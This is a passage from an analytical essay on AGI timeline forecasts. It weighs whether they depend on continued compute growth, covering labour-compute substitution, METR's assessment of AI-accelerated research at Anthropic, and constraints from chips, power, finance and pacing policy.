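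The revenue trend depends on growth in compute. Erdil calculated that the industry earned about $10,000 a year for each H100 (a standard AI chip) or equivalent, and that this figure had not risen since ChatGPT came out, so all the revenue growth had come from installing more chips. If the number of installed chips stopped growing, revenue would stop growing too, unless revenue per chip rose.

Erdil's other calculation uses compute directly. He argued that AI will need at least as much computing to do people's work as their brains use now. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per brain, eight billion people use 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second. Nvidia's data-centre chips could perform about 4 × 10²¹ at the end of 2024, so the gap was a factor of 2,000. Erdil projected that trends in chip prices and spending of $10 trillion a year would raise the total to 10²⁶ in twenty years. That is growth of about 1.7-fold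 a year, which would close the gap in 15 years. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, Wiblin says that available compute is tripling every year. At that rate, the gap would close in seven years, by late 2031.

Erdil's forecast therefore also depends on compute continuing to grow, though he means the chips that run AI rather than those that train it. A lasting halt in chip production would delay his date too. He disagrees with people who expect AGI sooner mainly about whether AI can speed up its own development without many more chips. He thinks that AI will not automate research much earlier than other office work, because research is just as messy, and that experiments need compute as well as ideas. In 2025 he gave only about a 10% chance that, within ten years, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months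 on a nearly fixed stock of chips.

### The replies, and Erdil's position in 2026

The growth that Erdil expected to slow has since sped up, at least at the largest AI companies. According to Wiblin, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was rising about eightfold a year in the first half of 2026, much faster than the supply of compute. The cost of renting an H100 had risen by 50% since December 2025. Both figures suggest that each chip was generating more revenue, which Erdil had not expected until AI had automated much of the economy. But six months is a short period, and Erdil extrapolated a different series from these companies' revenue.

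Other evidence from 2026 fits Erdil's view better. Wiblin describes trials in which AI still struggled to run a shop or café, which involved managing staff, suppliers and paperwork. He also points out that coding is a shrinking part of what people at AI companies do.

Erdil debated Kokotajlo in November 2026 on the podcast introduced in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation was 2040, about five years earlier than the forecast he made in 2025. The shift is larger if full automation includes physical work. By the end of 2027, he expected AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and robots that can fold laundry at roughly human speed.

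Kokotajlo replied that AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. The automated researchers would then fairly quickly fix weaknesses such as needing far more data than people do. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, accepts that today's models cannot do all office work because they lack basic learning abilities, but still expects superintelligence by 2030. On this view, Erdil may correctly identify what present AI lacks but overestimate how long it will take to fix.

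### Comparing the dates

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in what people are forecasting:

| Forecast | Milestone | Result | Growth it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, counting years | AGI | 4% by 2036 | None |
| Davidson, all versions | AGI | 8% by 2036 | Compute, in part |
| Roodman | Explosion of world output | Median 2047 | Accelerating economic growth |
| Hanson | Human level across AI's subfields | At least a century | Compute, unstated |
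| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Chips to run AI |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | Median about 2040 | Compute and algorithms |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | Median January 2029 | Compute and algorithms |

Erdil's date is eleven years after Halstead's, but the two forecasts are compatible. A company could prefer AI to its human programmers in 2029 while most other jobs still need people in 2039. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) goes further and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

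Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree more clearly when they forecast the same event, an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives it around 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Neither forecast depends on compute growth stopping, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast algorithms can improve and whether success at coding carries over to research, and has little to do with whether the supply of chips will keep growing. For the same reason, the match between Erdil's 2040 forecast and Cotra's adds little support for continued scaling.

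Only Roodman's model and Davidson's count of years avoid all four conditions, and neither offers much support for AGI by 2030. Davidson's formula, counting from the end of 2026, gives AGI about a 1% chance of arriving by then. Roodman's 95% range begins in 2031, although AGI could arrive years before it affected world output as much as his model projects. Forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 must therefore rely almost entirely on evidence about recent AI progress, and the methods that use this evidence are the most likely to share a premise.

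## Whether AI-driven research removes the dependence on compute

Forecasters who expect AGI by 2030 can accept that growth in compute may slow and still defend their dates. AI already does part of AI research, and if it improves algorithms fast enough, progress can continue on the chips that companies already have. A forecast that includes this feedback doesn't depend on compute continuing to grow, but it still depends on algorithms continuing to improve and on measured ability carrying over to real work.

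Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider the extreme case, a feedback loop in which better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI, at increasing speed. They discuss two possible obstacles. Researchers might need fast-growing compute to discover better algorithms, and training each new model takes time. According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts "disagree wildly" about whether such obstacles would stop this feedback loop.

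The objection doesn't depend on an explosion, though. In the example of the AI accountant, training compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms improved threefold. If growth in training compute fell to twofold, algorithms would have to improve sixfold a year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. On a logarithmic scale, that is 1.6 times as fast as before. Whether AI could speed up algorithmic progress that much depends on what extra research labour can achieve without extra research compute.

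### How far labour can replace compute

Researchers think of changes to a model and use compute to test them, so a shortage of either ideas or compute limits progress. But each can partly substitute for the other. Careful researchers can use less compute by designing smaller experiments, catching mistakes before a run starts and dropping unpromising ideas early.

Economists measure this room with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. If researchers become 1% dearer relative to compute, and the company responds by using 2% more compute per researcher, σ is 2. If it keeps the same mix whatever the prices are, σ is 0. The usual formula, giving labour *L* and compute *C* equal weight, is:

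research effort = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of *L* × *C*, a case economists call Cobb-Douglas. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases and compute stays the same.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | No limit |
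| 0.8 | 2.7× | 5.3× | 16× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is below 1, adding labour alone can speed up research only up to a limit. But with ten times the labour, σ values of 0.8 and 1 give similar results, so a company could speed up its research considerably before anyone could tell whether such a limit existed.

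Whether the feedback loop accelerates also depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles in the long run when research effort doubles, which is λ/β in the equation for algorithmic progress given earlier. Suppose that σ is 1 and that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the AI labour that the same chips supply. If research compute doubles too, research effort doubles, and progress accelerates as long as *r* is above 1. If research compute stays fixed, effort rises only by a factor of 1.4, and progress accelerates only if *r* is above 2.

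The growth rates in earlier sections give a rough value for *r*. If staff grew 1.6-fold a year, research compute grew 4.2-fold and algorithms improved 3.5-fold, *r* was about 1.3. The loop would then speed up if chips increased along with AI labour, and gradually slow down if they did not. But the interval for algorithmic improvement runs from twofold to 37-fold a year, so *r* could be anywhere from 0.7 to 3.8. The calculation may also be too pessimistic, because better AI might be more skilled at research as well as cheaper to run.

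### Evidence from before the acceleration

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during that time, so they could check how far the companies shifted towards compute.

They did this in two ways and got opposite answers. When they measured research compute in raw operations, σ was about 2.6, which means that labour can replace compute quite easily. They then assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current training runs, and counted how many of these each company could run. On that measure σ was close to zero, which means that labour can barely replace compute.

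A hypothetical example shows how the same history can support both results. Suppose compute becomes four times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and a company responds by using 16 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the fall in its relative price, so σ is 2. Now suppose the largest training runs also become 16 times bigger. An experiment at that scale then costs four times as much relative to pay, and the company still runs the same number of them per researcher. Since the number of experiments per researcher did not change with their relative price, σ is 0.

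So the answer depends on whether small experiments are good enough. The data are not enough to settle this. They cover only four companies, from a period when research labour was human and grew fairly slowly, so they include no company whose labour had suddenly become many times more productive.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) provides some evidence that small experiments can mislead. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each contributed. Together, these innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. The researchers estimated from the literature that other innovations added less than another tenfold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

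They then trained models of different sizes using the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The transformer's advantage grew with training compute. When they extrapolated to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of which came from the switch from the LSTM to the transformer. Much of the progress that seemed to come from many new ideas therefore came from one, whose value grew as companies bought more chips.

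Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives another example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefits were not obvious until models grew. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that better training data may explain much of the progress people attribute to algorithms, and that changing the statistical assumptions can change some estimates almost tenfold.

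If algorithmic gains depend on scale, a halt in the growth of training compute would slow them in two ways. Methods already in use would stop becoming more valuable, and researchers might overlook new ones that work only in larger models. A forecast that algorithms would keep improving threefold a year without more compute would then be too optimistic.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the argument but thinks the effect is small. He illustrates it with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only part of the model. It might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. Someone who compared models with and without it at the larger scale would credit algorithms with a fourfold gain, although nearly all of that came from the larger training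 run. But Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. A new model and its predecessor would then both use mixture of experts, so comparing them would mostly measure the gains from newer ideas, which the company could have used without more compute.

This is a good answer to the claim that companies' recent figures are badly inflated. It works less well for ideas like multi-query attention, whose value can't be seen until models are big enough. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data that would show how large the effect is.

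### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More direct evidence came on 5 November 2026, when METR published an assessment of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, with the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

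METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

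When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change in pace. That is harder to argue once Anthropic's recent unreleased models are included.

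METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors had mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

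Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and the reasons for giving AI most of the credit. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The doubling has some public support, but the 80% depends almost entirely on METR's judgement. An alternative explanation from nostalgebraist is that Anthropic was getting a boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got a year earlier. That would reduce AI's share without changing the measured pace.

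METR's assessment also cannot show what would happen if compute growth slowed. It found that progress could speed up without faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic's resources were growing rapidly at the time. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

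### How much labour a doubling takes

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress without more compute than expected, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. For example, if training compute and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one requires three units from algorithms. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but widens the range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up is uncertain.

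Labour is also only one of the inputs to better algorithms. If labour and research compute matter equally and σ is 1, labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up, so progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour multiple has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that the required multiple may now be about ten. Everyone at Anthropic would then get ten days' work done each day, which is worth far more than hiring nine extra people for every employee.

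Anthropic's staff informally reported an uplift of about 12, close to Cotra's figure. But people have previously misjudged how much AI helps them, and the other evidence is weaker. Anthropic said its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagreed with his modelling.

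METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Since both groups had AI, the result measures the gain from a few months' improvement in models rather than the whole benefit of AI. The experiment also covered only one kind of task, in which progress is easy to measure.

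In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, research effort can never more than double, no matter how much labour AI supplies. Cotra's estimate is already above that. A σ of 0.8 is still possible, because it allows up to a 16-fold increase. Davidson had always found later bottlenecks more plausible, so he changed his mind only a little on this point. This all assumes that the extra effort came from labour and that research compute had not grown unusually fast.

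### Tadepalli's reply

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes that assumption. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but research compute is separate. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, each chip for testing them becomes more valuable, so a sensible company will use more chips for testing. Tadepalli estimates that accounting for this extra research compute lowers AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

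His calculation uses an equation from Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of software progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

Here *L* is research labour, from people and AI together, and *C* is research compute. Each extra unit of compute adds progress in proportion to (*L*/*C*)^0.55. If AI quadruples *L*, each extra unit of compute adds more progress than it did before, until *C* has quadrupled too. So a company that can buy compute at a constant price, and that values each unit of progress equally, should increase compute by the same factor as labour.

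Quadrupling labour alone makes software progress 4^0.55, or 2.1, times as fast. Quadrupling research compute as well multiplies that by 4^0.45, or 1.9, for a total of four. On a logarithmic scale, labour provides 55% of the gain and compute 45% whenever both grow by the same factor. Splitting the 80% that METR attributed to AI in the same proportions gives 44% to AI and 36% to research compute. The other 20% is due to something else.

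The weak point is the constant price. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli concedes that this assumption is probably false. A company gets more research compute by buying chips in a tight market or by taking them from training and from paying customers, and each further chip is likely to cost more than the last. The company would then add less compute, and AI would deserve more of the credit. The same equation shows by how much, if AI quadruples research labour:

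| Rise in the cost of an extra chip when research compute doubles | Increase in research compute | Share of acceleration due to AI | Share due to research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 44% | 36% |
| 1.4× | 2.1× | 56% | 24% |
| 2× | 1.6× | 62% | 18% |
| No extra chips at any price | 1.0× | 80% | 0% |

AI's share passes 50% with a fairly modest rise in cost. The price of renting a standard AI chip rose by half within a few months in 2026, so some rise is likely and it seems too confident to say "below 50%". But research compute keeps a substantial share unless extra chips are very hard to get. Anthropic may also have been slow to move its chips, though Tadepalli doubts this because dividing up compute is among an AI company's most important decisions. One employee METR interviewed described being limited only by ideas and compute, no longer by code.

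Nobody has published how fast Anthropic's research compute grew before and after October 2025, which would decide the matter. Growth at the old rate would not explain an acceleration. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, Tadepalli's version requires about twice as much research compute as the old trend would have produced. Davidson says that compute growth has not accelerated. Anthropic's total spending has grown about fourfold a year since 2023. If that rate has been steady, Tadepalli's version requires research to be getting about twice its former share. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to measure how AI companies divide their compute and gives a snapshot from inside Anthropic. Publishing such figures regularly would make these claims easier to check.

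METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI, the company would have had little reason to buy the extra research compute, so METR could reasonably credit AI with the effects of that compute. But a forecaster asking whether progress would survive a chip shortage needs to know what AI can do without extra compute, which in the example above is a speed-up of 2.1 rather than four.

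### Could AI make up for a slowdown?

Greenblatt's equation also gives a rough estimate of how much research labour it would take to offset the slowdown described at the start of this section. Suppose that growth in both training compute and research compute falls from fourfold to twofold a year. Algorithms then have to improve 1.6 times as fast to make up for the smaller training runs, which takes 2.4 times as much research labour. Research compute also falls behind its old path by another factor of two each year. To make up for that, labour has to rise by a factor of 1.8 every year on top of its previous growth.

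After three years, the company would need about 13 times as much research labour as on the old path, plus some extra because it would run out of easy ideas sooner. This is a lot, but not obviously out of reach. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 earlier in 2026 and about 12 by the autumn. In METR's experiment, moving to a model released four months later sped up one task by a factor of 1.8. If AI kept helping researchers at anything like this rate, it could offset a moderate slowdown for several years.

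The result depends heavily on σ, which is 1 in Greenblatt's equation. If σ is 0.8 in the equal-weight formula, unlimited labour can make up for at most a 16-fold shortfall in research compute. Three years of halved growth would already create an eightfold shortfall, and research would also have to speed up further to replace the missing training compute. AI-driven research therefore makes a timeline less sensitive to compute, perhaps much less over two or three years, but the dependence could return over a decade.

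Labour and compute are also hard to separate because AI researchers themselves run on chips, so a shortage would limit how many of them a company could use unless each one needed less compute. Todd (2026) points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that better AI in turn brings in more revenue, which pays for more compute. The fast growth in AI labour so far has happened in companies that could afford more chips each year.

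### The November 2026 revision

The AI Futures Model included this feedback loop and limited how much extra labour can achieve without more compute for experiments, but its forecasts underestimated the effect. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

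The group responded by forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. This is AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than give up its AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, every member of the group thought it likely to arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work would exist before 2028.

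| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

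The model runs many times with different settings, and for the first row the group kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Fewer than 400 of 10,000 runs of Kokotajlo's version would meet this condition. When the group also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because the remaining runs had slower growth than those selected on the November condition alone.

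Keeping only those runs treats the speed-up as certain. Somebody who fully trusted the old model would be more doubtful. Suppose that METR had an 80% chance of reporting a speed-up this large if it was real, and a 10% chance if it was not. The report would then raise the probability that the speed-up was real from the model's 4% to only 25%. The group settled on a higher probability because it concluded that its model had been wrong, which is reasonable given how much other evidence also suggested the speed-up was real. But it could not establish what the model had got wrong, so it is hard to know how far to trust the same model's forecast for 2027.

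The five methods are also not independent. Each relies on METR's report, Anthropic's data or Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity. If reinforcement learning or extra research compute caused much of the speed-up, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason. This shared premise is separate from continued growth in compute, and newer.

The early dates depend less on future growth in compute, since a forecast for late 2027 depends mostly on chips that companies already have or have ordered. Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures group that progress will keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, partly because compute could still become a bottleneck. But he expects AI progress to be two to three times as fast once AI does all of the research, even without further acceleration.

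## What could break the trends and which forecasts would fail

The world's supply of AI computing is still growing very fast, but growth has slowed since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the combined power of all AI chips sold so far has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. It estimates that newly sold capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success and Nvidia's H100 chip set off a surge.

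Part of the gap between 3.3 and 2.5 comes from the periods the figures cover, since only the first includes 2023. But the stock would slow down anyway, because its growth rate drifts towards that of the additions. Suppose that the stock rises from 10 units to 33 in a year, so companies add 23, and that additions then grow 2.5-fold a year:

| Year | Units added | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
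|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 33 | 3.3× |
| 1 | 57.5 | 90.5 | 2.7× |
| 2 | 144 | 234 | 2.6× |
| 3 | 359 | 594 | 2.5× |

Older chips soon make up such a small part of the total that the stock grows at nearly the same rate as the additions.

By the same arithmetic, if chip sales stalled at 23 units a year, the stock would still grow 1.7-fold in the first year, 1.4-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Epoch AI does not account for chips that companies retire, which makes little difference while sales grow fast but would matter in a long stall. If chips lasted five years, the stock would stop growing at 115 units.

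### When the largest companies run out of room

The leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

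A company's use of AI chips can grow faster than the world's supply only if the company takes a larger share of that supply. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If their use started from 20% and kept growing fourfold a year, they would need every AI chip in the world by mid-2031 with the supply tripling each year, or by mid-2029 with it growing 2.5-fold. In practice they would reach the limit sooner, because Google, Meta and others want chips too.

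After that, even if nothing went wrong, the leading companies' compute could grow no faster than the supply. In the AI accountant example, if growth in training compute fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, the wait would lengthen from 2.8 years to 3.4, or to 4.2 if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion.

Even 2.5-fold annual growth in computing may be hard to sustain. Chips give about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so spending has to rise by about 90% a year to cover the rest. Spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70% a year. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies and their suppliers might spend $1 trillion in 2027. If that grew by about 90% a year, it would reach about $14 trillion in 2031, more than a tenth of the world's present output.

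Epoch AI doesn't expect AI progress to stop abruptly when growth in compute slows. Constant spending would add to the stock of compute for years, chips would keep improving, and companies could still train new models on the compute they had. But it considers the current growth unsustainable "unless the world fundamentally changes soon".

### Construction

A company can rent a few hundred chips within days, but larger expansions take longer to build. Epoch AI gives these rough lead times, from the decision to invest until the computing is ready:

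| Spending on compute | What the company has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power station | 2–3 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. The same article also uses a figure of eight months, and gives four as a possibility. In 2025 OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year, which would take it to a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to allow for lead times. A trillion dollars was 1.8 tenfold steps away, so adding one year per step would have delayed the date by less than two years.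 Epoch AI's delay is five years because it assumes that investors wait to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next, so the delays accumulate.

So far they have not waited. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had been doubling every nine months. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one that size typically takes about two years.

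Colossus needed only about 300 megawatts, though, and the next generation of sites is several times larger. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1,500 megawatts, will take four or five years to build. If construction slowed, a company could still keep its training runs growing for a year or two by giving them compute it would otherwise use for experiments. Algorithmic progress might then slow before growth in training compute did.

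### Chips

TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, and its factories are mostly in Taiwan. It depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and three companies supply most of the fast memory used in the chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) explains that production can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, and memory was perhaps the tightest limit in late 2025.

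Chip suppliers are expanding. TSMC said in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion on capacity that year, though Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that customers were still asking for more. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But one way to make chips faster is nearly used up. Halving the number of bits used to store each number makes chips run about twice as fast, and common formats have already gone from 32 bits to eight or four.

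A memory shortage would slow growth gradually, and chip prices would give some warning. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could stop most new supply at once. Nothing like that happened in the period forecasters use to estimate growth rates.

AI companies also have to divide their chips between research and paying customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models grows about 3.4-fold a year, while demand seems to grow about tenfold. The demand figure is a rough guess based on how much text Google and other companies process. If it is right, a company could buy chips at the usual rate and still have to choose between experiments and sales. Better hardware and software ease the pressure somewhat. In a recent year, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

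### Electricity

*AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030. Another tenfold increase by 2035 would need more electricity than all American customers buy today. Horton, who worked on energy policy for the British government, reports waits of more than five years for large gas turbines and high-voltage transformers. Of the 12 gigawatts of data centres planned for 2026, only a third were under construction.

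Expanding the power supply for American AI from 5 to 50 gigawatts in five years means increasing it 1.6-fold a year. Chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so computing could grow 2.2-fold a year. Even if the power arrives on time, that would be a little slower than worldwide chip sales are growing now.

Equipment makers are wary of expanding. After a wave of power-station building in the United States ended in the early 2000s, ABB closed transformer factories and cut a tenth of its transformer staff. The industry has good reason to fear overcapacity, as the electricity forecasts of the 1970s showed, but its caution now makes a shortage more likely.

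Some in the energy industry think data centres can avoid the grid by using solar panels and batteries, which are quick to make. Horton replies that this works at 100 megawatts but not at a gigawatt, because a private network of that size needs the same transformers. Still, companies have kept finding power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and companies can also build outside the United States. Electricity is therefore a bigger problem for forecasts that need growth to continue into the 2030s than for those that need it until 2028.

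### Borrowing

The largest cloud companies now spend most of their operating profits on data centres and equipment, so further growth increasingly depends on debt. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports a Bank of England estimate that these companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total. The Bank put their potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion when leases, guarantees and purchase commitments are included, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

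The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) calls this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one area is now more likely to spread. It also describes repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn. But the report assesses risks to the financial system and does not predict a fall in AI investment. It says this investment has supported global growth, the recent market swings spread little, and the British financial system has coped well.

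Spending shows no sign of breaking its trend yet. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their investment since GPT-4's release in 2023, as Epoch had projected. Revenue has also helped sustain the trend. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Credit can disappear much faster than a power station can fall behind schedule, so I expect a financial break to come with the least warning. Weak demand for AI's work could also cause one. If AI kept scoring well on tests but did less paid work than investors hoped, revenue would fall short, lenders would lend less and compute would grow more slowly. A forecaster who treated the conditions for continued scaling as independent would miss this chain of effects.

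### Deliberate limits

AI companies or governments could also slow progress on purpose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants slower development. He proposes a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI.

Anthropic has begun to slow its own work. It postponed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. It will also wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it for research on later models. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, which cites Reuters.

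Making researchers wait to use new models reduces the feedback from AI to AI research without taking away any chips. Suppose the newest model would make researchers 12 times as productive, and the part of that multiplier above 1 doubles every five months, as Kokotajlo estimated for coding. Researchers would still be 11.3 times as productive with a 14-day wait, and 8.3 times with a 90-day wait. So the proposed law's 90-day wait would reduce their productivity by about 30%, while Anthropic's own 14-day rule would barely change it.

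Stronger limits are possible. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support work on ways to control the pace of AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose domestic rules that they argue would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. New York state has put a moratorium on new data centres, for environmental and local reasons.

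No such pacing law currently exists, though, and six weeks is a small delay for forecasts measured in years. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so competitors are still using the feedback that Amodei wants to limit. Governments are more likely to impose limits if powerful AI seems close, so evidence for a short timeline also makes a break in the trends from such limits more likely.

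### Four breaks traced through the methods

The causes above mostly affect compute growth. The table adds two other downward breaks and one upward break. "Too early" means AI arrives after the forecast date.

| Method | Compute growth halves | Returns to compute fall | Test scores stop carrying over to work | AI research speeds progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-based models with a set growth path | Too early | Too early | Too early if tests set the requirement | Too late |
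| AI Futures Model | Too early if growth slows more than projected | Too early | Too early from time horizons, less so from uplift | Too late if the speed-up is larger than modelled |
| Time-horizon and ECI trend lines | Too early | Too early | Right about scores, too early about work | Too late |
| Individuals who follow the trend | Too early until they revise | Too early until they revise | Too early | Too late until they revise |
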